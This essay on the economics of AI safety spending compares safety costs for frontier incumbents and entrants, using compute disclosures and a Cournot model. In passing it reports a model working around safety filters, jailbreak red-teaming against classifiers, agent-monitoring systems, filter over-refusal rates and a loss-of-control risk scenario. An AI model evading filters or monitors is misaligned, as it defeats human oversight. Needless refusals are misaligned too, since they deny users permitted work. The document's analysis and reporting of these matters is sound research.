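# AI safety spending, large incumbents and competitiveness

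## What counts as safety spending and which firms are compared

Safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time that an AI developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to reduce harm from its models. The harm may come from people, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack, or from the model itself, when it does something its user didn't ask for. As of late 2026, this spending affects how the leading companies train their models, when they release them, who may use them and how much each answer costs to produce.

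People who study AI policy disagree about its effect on competition. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a paper on the political economy of AI rules, repeats the common claim that the cost of complying with regulation can further concentrate sales in a few firms. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn instead that a firm that invests heavily in reducing risk may fall behind rivals that put speed first. Both claims could be true, for different firms and different kinds of spending.

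### What developers pay for

Safety research looks for ways to understand and steer models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes research that ended up in a product. The company, which makes the Claude models, drew on its interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) to build a detector that needs little compute and uses Claude's internal signals to flag suspicious requests.

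Testing before release means measuring what a new model can do, including capabilities its maker doesn't want it to have. Companies give the model standard sets of questions and use red teams, who attack it to find its weak points. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

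A safeguard works on a model while it is in use, for instance by blocking dangerous answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one model in two forms. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that sent questions on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of those filters, and at launch only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

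Security spending protects a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, from theft. Monitoring means checking a running model for problems, and incident response means dealing with the problems found. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of a later version, Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety filters in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked.

Safety spending includes outside audits and documentation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the company's pre-release tests, is 319 pages long, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

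Delaying a model hurts a firm's sales and competitive position more than its cash. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to secure the weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend.

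### Fixed cost, variable cost and lost time

A fixed cost does not depend on how much the firm sells. A variable cost grows with each unit sold, which here means each answer. If a developer spends F on safety for a model plus v on each answer, and sells q answers, its safety cost per answer is F/q + v. As sales grow, F/q shrinks and v stays the same, which is why much of the argument about large and small firms depends on which costs are fixed.

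| Kind of spending | Main form of the cost | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Fixed | Little |
| Testing before release | Fixed, and due again for each new model | Lost time while the launch waits for results |
| Safeguards on models in use | Variable: computing power on each answer | Fixed cost of building the filter |
| Security | Fixed | Lost time if training waits for it |
| Monitoring and incident response | Variable: more use means more to check | Fixed cost of building the system |
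| Outside audits | Fixed | Lost time if the release waits for them |
| Documentation | Fixed | Little |
| Delay | Lost time | Idle staff and computers, unless other projects use them |

The sorting is rough. The AI researcher Jan Leike drew similar distinctions in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, when chatbots were new. He separated the cost of developing an aligned model, any loss in its performance, and the time needed to get it ready for customers. He judged that most of the development cost did not depend on the model's size, but that a more expensive model justifies a larger safety effort. The cost of safety work can therefore be independent of sales and still vary with the model's capability. A small firm with a modest model may have little reason to run the most demanding tests.

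Fixed spending can also reduce variable costs. Anthropic's first filters of the kind described above added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, and the research that produced the internal detector helped cut that to about 1%. The savings from such research grow with the number of answers a company sells.

The safety tax is what a developer loses in performance, cost or speed by making a model safer. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI risk, describes a range from no tax, where a developer has no reason to release the unsafe version, to a maximum tax, where making the model safe destroys all its usefulness. Researchers also use narrower definitions. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares a safety-trained model with a counterpart that lacks the training, and counts only the loss in usefulness on harmless questions. Leike proposed a measure closer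 to money. If the safer model needs T% more computing power per answer to perform as well as the other, the tax is T%. For example, if it must write two answers and keep the better one to match the other model's performance, the tax is 100%.

Safety spending and the tax don't always rise together. A developer may pay for years of research to produce a safeguard that customers hardly notice, while a crude filter may cost little to build but annoy many of them. The filters on Fable 5 fell between these extremes, sometimes catching harmless requests but activating in fewer than 5% of sessions. The tax can also be negative. Training a model to follow instructions is alignment work, and Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred the model with that training to models of similar size without it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety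 technique when it is simple to add and barely reduces a model's abilities.

### Spending that law requires, the public expects or a firm chooses

The law now requires part of this work. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares these laws. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most risk management was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026. A framework that a company first published voluntarily can therefore later become a legal requirement.

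Expectation lies somewhere between the two. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, urged companies to take steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Amodei says companies also face pressure from job candidates. When several candidates tell a company that they turned it down over a safety practice, the company takes more interest in that practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press. The six-week delay was a free choice, as is the experimental 14-day wait Anthropic has promised before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research to improve later ones.

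Who pays for safety depends on whether the law requires the spending. A legal duty applies to every firm the law covers, including rivals, while a firm that spends voluntarily bears the cost alone unless others do the same.

### The firms

An incumbent already holds a large share of the market, while an entrant has little or no share and is trying to win one. As of December 2026, the clearest incumbents are the frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train some of the most capable models that exist. Entry at this level is expensive. Bengio and colleagues estimated that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and expected the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

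Makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are some months behind makers of closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in cybersecurity, of 6 to 7 months for the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), said that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That is an upper range, and Raschka's method leaves out models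 that companies have finished but kept private.

Buyers may not mind a model that is a few months behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. An entrant can also be rich. Amazon, which is on the list, is a newcomer near the frontier of model-making but one of the largest companies in the world, so a fixed cost that would stop a start-up would have little effect on it.

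Smaller model developers train their own models, often for one language, industry or price range, but these are less capable than frontier models. They have less money and computing power, and Bengio and colleagues note that smaller organisations often cannot study training methods as well as the leading companies can. Other companies build products on someone else's large model instead of training their own. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which an application company customises Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, and pays Alibaba's cloud service to run it. Headcount is a poor guide to market position, because companies that sell AI products can have very few employees relative to their sales. *AI and the Economy* (2026) cites press reports of Medvi, a telehealth start-up with two employees and expected annual revenue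 of about $1.8 billion.

### Why a developer may spend too little

A profit-seeking company weighs the cost of safety against the losses it expects to bear itself. Bengio and colleagues list reasons why those losses are smaller than the total harm. Many harms fall on people outside the company. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. Other harms are spread thinly over many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. Courts may not make companies pay for the harm they don't already bear, because model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility, and it is unclear how existing liability law divides it.

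Suppose a developer bears one fifth of the harm that its models cause. An extra dollar of safety work pays for itself only if it prevents at least five dollars of total harm. The developer will skip any work that prevents between one and five dollars of harm per dollar spent, although society would gain from it.

Competition can widen the gap, since a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that start-ups face pressure to survive. A start-up that misses its growth targets may lose its investors, so it has reason to spend less on protection against rare disasters. The paper also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research prioritised more or much more. This is weak evidence that companies underspend, because the question was about research priorities,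 not company budgets.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little in safety, even when its customers value it, because the provider does not collect the full value its safety work creates for others.

The argument for underspending is strongest for safety work that benefits people who are not customers, such as protection against biological weapons. It is weaker for training that makes a model more helpful, which developers have good reason to pay for because buyers notice the result. Amodei believes that competition for staff and reputation counters underspending, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", though he grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He runs a company that recruits on its reputation for safety, so his view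 of how strong this effect is needs independent support.

### What an advantage would look like

Safety spending favours incumbents if they are better off, relative to entrants, than they would have been without it. Four measures can show this.

- **Market share.** Economists often combine the shares in the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share. Four equal firms score 2,500. One firm with 70% and three with 10% score 5,200.
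- **Entry.** Fewer new developers start up, or more give up before they have a product to sell.
- **Profit.** Incumbents earn more because fewer rivals challenge them, even after they have paid for safety.
- **Price.** Buyers pay more for a model of the same quality.

No single measure shows how safety spending affects competition, because AI markets have other reasons to concentrate. *AI and the Economy* points out that average cost falls as a firm grows, with or without safety rules, because training is expensive and each additional answer costs little. Prices can also mislead. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) for Fable 5 in June 2026 and $8 for its successor in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both versions had strong safeguards. The price might have fallen further without them, but only a comparison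 with a similar market that lacked the safety spending could show whether it would have.

How safety spending affects a firm's position against its rivals is a separate question, and the effect can favor either large or small firms. A rule that imposes the same cost on every developer may keep a small firm out of the market without changing the order of the leaders. A leader that chooses to spend more than its rivals may lose ground to that same small firm.

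Anthropic's six-week delay shows how hard it is to measure a single firm's losses. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", and it is nearly half the 93-day gap Raschka found between the best closed and open-weight models. But a late start to pretraining need not delay a release by the same amount. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company would simply spend the time and computing power on the later stages of training other models. The lasting damage also depends on how easily customers can switch. Leike thought that business customers who use a model through a programming interface could switch very cheaply, so even a 10% tax might lose a developer many of them in the long run. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* assumes instead that switching is costly and ties customers to the dominant providers. In that case, a leader could fall behind for six weeks and keep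 most of its buyers.

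## What safety work costs in compute, time and sales

A frontier developer has limited computing power, and a chip that is running a safety experiment can't serve customers or train a better model at the same time. Outsiders would need a breakdown of a firm's spending by purpose to work out how much it gives up, and developers publish very little such data.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before a planned public share sale, gives the most detailed financial picture of a frontier developer. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports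 that compute is the company's largest operating expense and that it has committed at least $542 billion more to it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the political and liability risks listed in the prospectus.

These totals don't separate safety from other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The research institute Epoch AI broke down the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers in February 2026, also without a separate category for safety.

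| Expense, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for answering requests | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | Included above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

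Safety spending may appear in any of these rows, as experiments in the first, filters on customers' requests in the second, and researchers' pay in the third. The Anthropic figures are less certain than the others because they come from press reports, while the Chinese companies published their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

Anthropic has released one direct estimate, which put safety work at about 6% of its research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic warned against treating the share as a measure of its whole safety effort, because safety research tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*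 (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for outside evaluators to monitor figures like this one.

If the 6% share from the July week was typical, safety research used at most about $540 million of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. The true figure is lower because some of that compute served customers. A small share of a large firm's budget can still exceed an entrant's whole budget. Six percent of Anthropic's spending on research compute in 2025 would have been about $246 million, while Minimax spent $142 million on all its research compute in nine months of that year.

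Outsiders have to guess how much other companies spend on safety. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, but notes that companies rarely disclose how they allocate it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead of money. It uses a language model to judge, from titles alone, which of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. This method gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project and misses security, filters and anything unpublished.

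Companies have promised larger shares of spending to safety than the one share that has been published. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of compute. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of today's amount is 5% of the amount it has two years later. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) reported that, according to people familiar with the team, it never received that share and the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

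In the same month, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, but it counts only compute. A budget that also counted salaries would probably give safety a larger share.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a better form of disclosure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every computing job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capability research, so a company's safety share could come out lower than its own estimate. They think strong auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect a large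 cut in capability research, but the error would be about as large as the only safety share a company has published.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

Gan's paper asks where a frontier developer should find extra compute for safety. The model divides all compute into a share x for capability research, which makes models stronger, a share s for safety research and a share i for customers:

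x + s + i = 1

If s rises by one percentage point, then x or i must fall by one point.

The model starts from an assumed split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. It covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programmers' work to outperforming the top experts. At full speed, the probability that people permanently lose control of AI during this period is 75%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them judgments, not estimates. The model gives the same answer about who should pay if the probability is 25%.

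If the extra safety compute comes from customers' share, stronger models still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of the compute used to provide it, so customers lose proportionally less value than compute. In the main case, they may lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. The developer can then cut their share of compute from 45% to 35.2% and raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. The probability falls to 51% if the developer spends most of the extra safety compute early, when models are weaker and there are fewer chips, so customers lose less.

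If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers keep their share, but every advance arrives later. The pace of research in this model also scales with the square root of its compute share. Halving that share slows the work to about 71% of its former pace, and the period lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. A square root is an exponent of 0.5, close to the 0.45 that *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes from another model of AI progress.

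The slower pace lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but it also means people live with each level's dangers for longer. In the main case, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, and a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more risk than a unit taken from customers.

But customers also lose from the delay, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when the period ends. How much they lose from the second wait depends on how much of the released compute they could use. Gan finds that if customers could use more than 63.5% of the developer's compute after the period ends, they lose less when the developer takes compute from them now than when it takes it from capability research. Below that threshold, taking it from capability research is less harmful to them.

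| Share of compute customers could use afterwards | Risk removed per unit of service lost, if customers give up compute | The same, if capability research gives it up | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, taking compute from it does less harm than taking it from customers, however much customers could use later, because a small cut to a large share causes little delay. If it starts with less than 42%, taking compute from customers does less harm in both rows of the table. But once customers have given up about 30% of their services, each further loss hurts them so much that it becomes less harmful in both cases to take compute from capability research.

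Gan then applies the model to Anthropic's accounts. Compute for paying customers was at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for other uses in that half-year. Since 73% is above 64%, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% also includes free users and the company's own use of Claude, which weakens the evidence. Gan acknowledges that capability research alone could be below 64%. Gan also cites estimates for OpenAI of about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

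The model has no prices and only one developer. It represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on delay, so they never react. It can therefore show which source of compute would hurt customers least, but not what the developer would lose to competitors. A developer might well prefer the other source. Taking compute from customers lowers this quarter's revenue, but the firm may lose its lead if it takes compute from research instead. Gan infers from the prospectus that Anthropic already sells less computing power than customers would buy, to keep more for research. If so, the company values an hour of research compute above the revenue from selling that hour.

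An entrant has less choice about where to find compute for safety work. Answering requests made up less than 5% of Z.ai's compute spending in the first half of 2025. Even if Z.ai had turned away every customer, it would have freed very little for safety, and any more would have had to come from its research or its investors.

### Slower answers, wrong refusals and weaker models

Some safety measures affect customers directly, mainly the filters on a model in use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first filters, which are separate models trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get round Claude's safety training, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically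 significant in the sample. An earlier prototype was hard to break but refused far too many harmless requests.

The extra computing was the larger problem. The filters increased computing use by 23.7%, so a company with a fixed number of chips can give only 81% as many answers with them as without. When demand exceeds capacity, as Anthropic says it has in the past, the filters directly reduce sales.

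Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that works in two stages. A low-compute detector checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful filter. For example, if the detector adds 0.1% to the compute for every answer, and the filter adds 20% but runs on only 4% of exchanges, the average overhead is 0.1% + 0.04 × 20%, or 0.9%. Anthropic's actual overhead was about 1%. Wrong refusals also fell, to 0.05% of ordinary traffic, because a false alarm in the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

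That difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a large developer. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, or about $2.4 billion. If filters had covered all of that traffic, a 23.7% overhead would have added about $570 million and a 1% overhead about $24 million. The saving of about $546 million is close to the $540 million ceiling on the company's safety research compute in the same months. The real saving was probably smaller, since not every request needs these filters, but the comparison shows that some safety research can pay for itself.

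When dangerous requests are rare, even a filter with a low rate of wrong refusals can block more harmless requests than dangerous ones. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest will stop about 50 harmless requests for every dangerous one it receives. These wrong refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly among customers, because a biologist or a security engineer asks more questions that resemble dangerous ones than a novelist does. The rate can therefore be high for the customers who would pay most for the model's knowledge of biology or security, even if the average is low. Fable 5 passes such questions to a weaker model, so these customers get a worse answer instead of a refusal.

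Monitoring mostly uses compute, because people review very little of what the systems flag. IT之家 reports how Anthropic monitors AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In August 2026, one system checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions before they took effect and blocked about 0.002%. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

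Training can make a model safer without raising the cost of each answer, but the model may get worse at other things. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that OpenAI's training made its model worse at several standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in removed much of the loss. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that similar training at Anthropic made small models worse on many tests, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. If that pattern still holds, makers of small models lose more performance from the same training.

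Models that reason at length before answering can lose more of their ability through safety training. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues trained such a model to refuse dangerous requests outright, and its average score on reasoning tests fell by about 31 percentage points. The score fell by only about 7 points when they instead used examples that included reasoning about safety before the answer, but the model then gave many more harmful answers than the one trained to refuse outright.

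These experiments are a poor guide to what a frontier developer loses today. The 2022 models were far weaker than current ones. Huang and colleagues added safety training to a finished model, while a developer can combine it with the rest of training and correct losses as they appear. To measure the loss directly, a company would have to build a frontier model twice, once without the safety training, and publish the results of both.

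### Customers who object to the conditions

A safety measure can lose customers even when it doesn't change a model's answers. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the rule applied on every platform that offered the models, even to organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic had stored nothing. A bank or law firm may have confidentiality duties that make such storage unacceptable.

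Anthropic had the retention rule because some attackers steal a business customer's login details and use the model in its name, which Anthropic says is hard to detect without watching the traffic. On September 1, after 12 weeks, it announced a different arrangement. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system, developed with more than 100 customers and three cloud providers, that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

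The first rule thus lost Anthropic goodwill and required new engineering work, and for some customers the company then went without the stored data it had called necessary. The effect on sales is harder to establish, because no published figures separate it from other causes of slower growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. Revenue had more than doubled in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz lists the retention rule among the reasons for the slowdown, along with unpopular versions of another Claude model, a strong new model from OpenAI and possibly seasonal effects.

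Losing even 2% of third-quarter revenue would cost about $340 million, more than the $270 million quarterly ceiling given above for safety research compute. Anthropic could probably offset some of the loss by selling the unused capacity to other customers while demand exceeds supply. Resale would no longer provide that offset if supply caught up, or if the customers who left would have bought much more later.

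Restricting access to a model has a similar cost. By limiting Mythos 5 at launch, Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else who wanted the version with fewer filters. Gan notes that Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus about such limits, and about releases it has delayed so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities.

### What a delay costs

The cost of a delay depends on how fast everyone else is moving. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. During a wait of t months, the horizon at the frontier therefore grows by a factor of

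2^(t / 3.6)

Sixty days is about 1.97 months, which gives a factor of about 1.5. The table also includes Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay, and a 90-day wait, the upper end of the range Amodei has proposed for a legal waiting period.

| Wait | Growth of the frontier's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| 60 days | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times |

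If the best models could do 27-hour tasks at the start, they could do tasks of about 40 hours after 60 days and 48 hours after 90. A firm that made no progress in that time would fall behind by the difference.

These factors are an upper bound on what a firm loses, because no firm would stop all work during a delay. A firm that postpones a training run can use its chips for something else. A developer that keeps a new model out of its own research for 60 days can continue using the old one, so it loses only the extra speed the new model would have brought.

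The calculation also assumes that the frontier would advance just as fast without the firm. If the firm is the leader, its own models account for part of the measured progress, and its rivals must first catch up. Given the 93-day gap that Raschka measured, a leader that paused for 60 days would still be about a month ahead of the open-weight developers, but another closed developer that was only weeks behind could overtake it.

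Growth in computing power also makes a late start easier to make up. In Gan's model, halving the research share delays the end of the period by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute did not grow. The slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages, and it may also be able to copy what its rivals have learned.

A longer time horizon doesn't bring a proportional gain in sales, either. A customer who uses a model for one-hour tasks gains little when the frontier moves from 27 hours to 40. For an upper bound on lost sales, suppose that Anthropic's revenue had grown steadily at 45% a quarter and that a 60-day delay had pushed all of that growth back by 60 days. Its third-quarter revenue would have been about 22%, or $3.6 billion, lower, which is more than ten times the ceiling on a quarter's safety research compute. The assumption is extreme, because much of the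 growth came from customers adopting models that were already on sale. But even if the loss were a tenth as large, the delay would cost more than the research itself. This helps explain why, in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down much unless the rest of the industry does too.

The bound applies to a single wait. If a developer waits 60 days with every new model and can't begin the next until the wait is over, it is 180 days behind after three models, and the frontier's horizon grows by a factor of about 3.1 in that time. Each wait would also set the developer back further if progress sped up. If AI systems speed up AI research and the doubling time falls to two months, the frontier's horizon almost doubles during a 60-day wait.

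## Why the same fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

The usual argument that safety duties favour large firms is based on F/q, the fixed safety cost F divided by the number of answers a developer sells, q. If F is $2 million, F/q is 10 cents for a developer that sells 20 million answers and a hundredth of a cent for one that sells 20 billion. Both pay the same variable cost per answer, v.

The gap is just as wide relative to revenue. A duty that costs $2 million takes 10% of revenue at a company with $20 million in sales, but 0.01% at one with $20 billion. *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent*, an article from R Street, a US think tank that favours free markets, describes a start-up with 50 employees and $10 million in revenue. Three compliance specialists and their systems would cost it about $500,000 a year, or 5% of its revenue.

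Shares of revenue can mislead, though, because a firm pays its fixed costs out of what remains after variable costs. If the $20 million company keeps 30 cents of each dollar, it has $6 million for research, training and other fixed costs, and the duty takes a third of that. A start-up may have nothing left over and pay the duty with its investors' money. Investors care about future sales, so if they expect revenue to grow tenfold in two years, they will see the duty as closer to 1% of revenue than 10%.

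A fixed duty can make it unprofitable for a small firm to enter or stay in the market, but it doesn't directly raise the firm's price. Once the firm has decided to stay, its best price depends on what buyers will pay and what one more answer costs to produce, and the duty's fixed cost, F, affects neither. The duty's effect on competition therefore depends on how many firms can earn enough to cover F.

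### How many firms a market can support

Economists often use the Cournot model to explain why the same fixed cost weighs more on a small firm. In this model, each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price adjusts until buyers purchase the total amount. The model suits AI fairly well because developers contract for computing capacity long before they sell the answers it produces.

Let n be the number of firms, all identical, and Q the total quantity they sell. The highest price any buyer would pay is a, and the price falls by b for each extra unit sold, so the price is a − bQ. Each unit costs a firm c to produce, and each firm also pays a fixed cost F. A firm that sells q units makes a profit of

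(a − bQ − c)q − F

If the firm sells one more unit, it earns the margin a − bQ − c on that unit but loses bq from the lower price on the units it was already selling. It expands until the two are equal. Since Q = nq, this gives q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)). The margin is then bq, so each firm earns bq², or (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²), before fixed costs.

New firms enter as long as this amount is more than F. Entry stops when the two are equal, which gives

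n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

Suppose a − c is 100 and b is 1. The table shows what happens at different safety costs. The last column is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration.

| Costs | Firms | Sales per firm | Price minus c | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 100 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 1,111 |
| F = 200 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 1,667 |
| F = 400 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 2,500 |
| F = 100, plus a safety cost of 10 per unit | 8 | 10 | 20 | 1,250 |

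The second and fourth rows allow a fair comparison because each remaining firm spends an extra 100 on safety in both. Three firms leave when the cost is fixed, but only one leaves when it varies with sales. Buyers pay more when the cost varies, however, because firms pass on much of a variable cost, so a rule that keeps more firms in the market can still cost customers more.

In the formula, n + 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of F. A 1% increase in F therefore lowers n + 1 by about 0.5%. Larger increases have a proportionally smaller effect, so doubling F lowers n + 1 by 29% and quadrupling F halves it.

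Having fewer firms raises prices, but it doesn't always leave society as a whole worse off. In the first row, nine firms each pay 100 to do much the same work, but the sum of buyers' gains and firms' profits would be highest with four firms. Too many enter because each new firm ignores the profit it takes from the others. This calculation leaves out other benefits of having more firms, such as a wider range of research ideas.

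The results also depend on how firms compete. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) cites an older finding by Dasgupta and Stiglitz that when firms sell identical products and compete only on price, only one firm can survive if there is any fixed cost, because two would undercut each other until neither could cover it. AI models differ enough for several developers to charge more than their variable cost, but a given fixed cost does more damage as the models become closer substitutes.

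Incumbents of any size also have an advantage over entrants because they have already paid some sunk costs. A cost is sunk if a firm can't recover it by leaving the market. An incumbent that has built a monitoring system can ignore that cost when deciding whether to stay, while an entrant must count the full cost of building one. Vickers (1989), in *The Nature of Costs and the Number of Firms at Cournot Equilibrium*, found that the possible number of firms can vary widely when fixed costs are not sunk.

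### Training costs at the frontier and below it

The effect of a duty depends on the size of a firm's other fixed costs, which are very large for a frontier developer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 computing operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to that post points out that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

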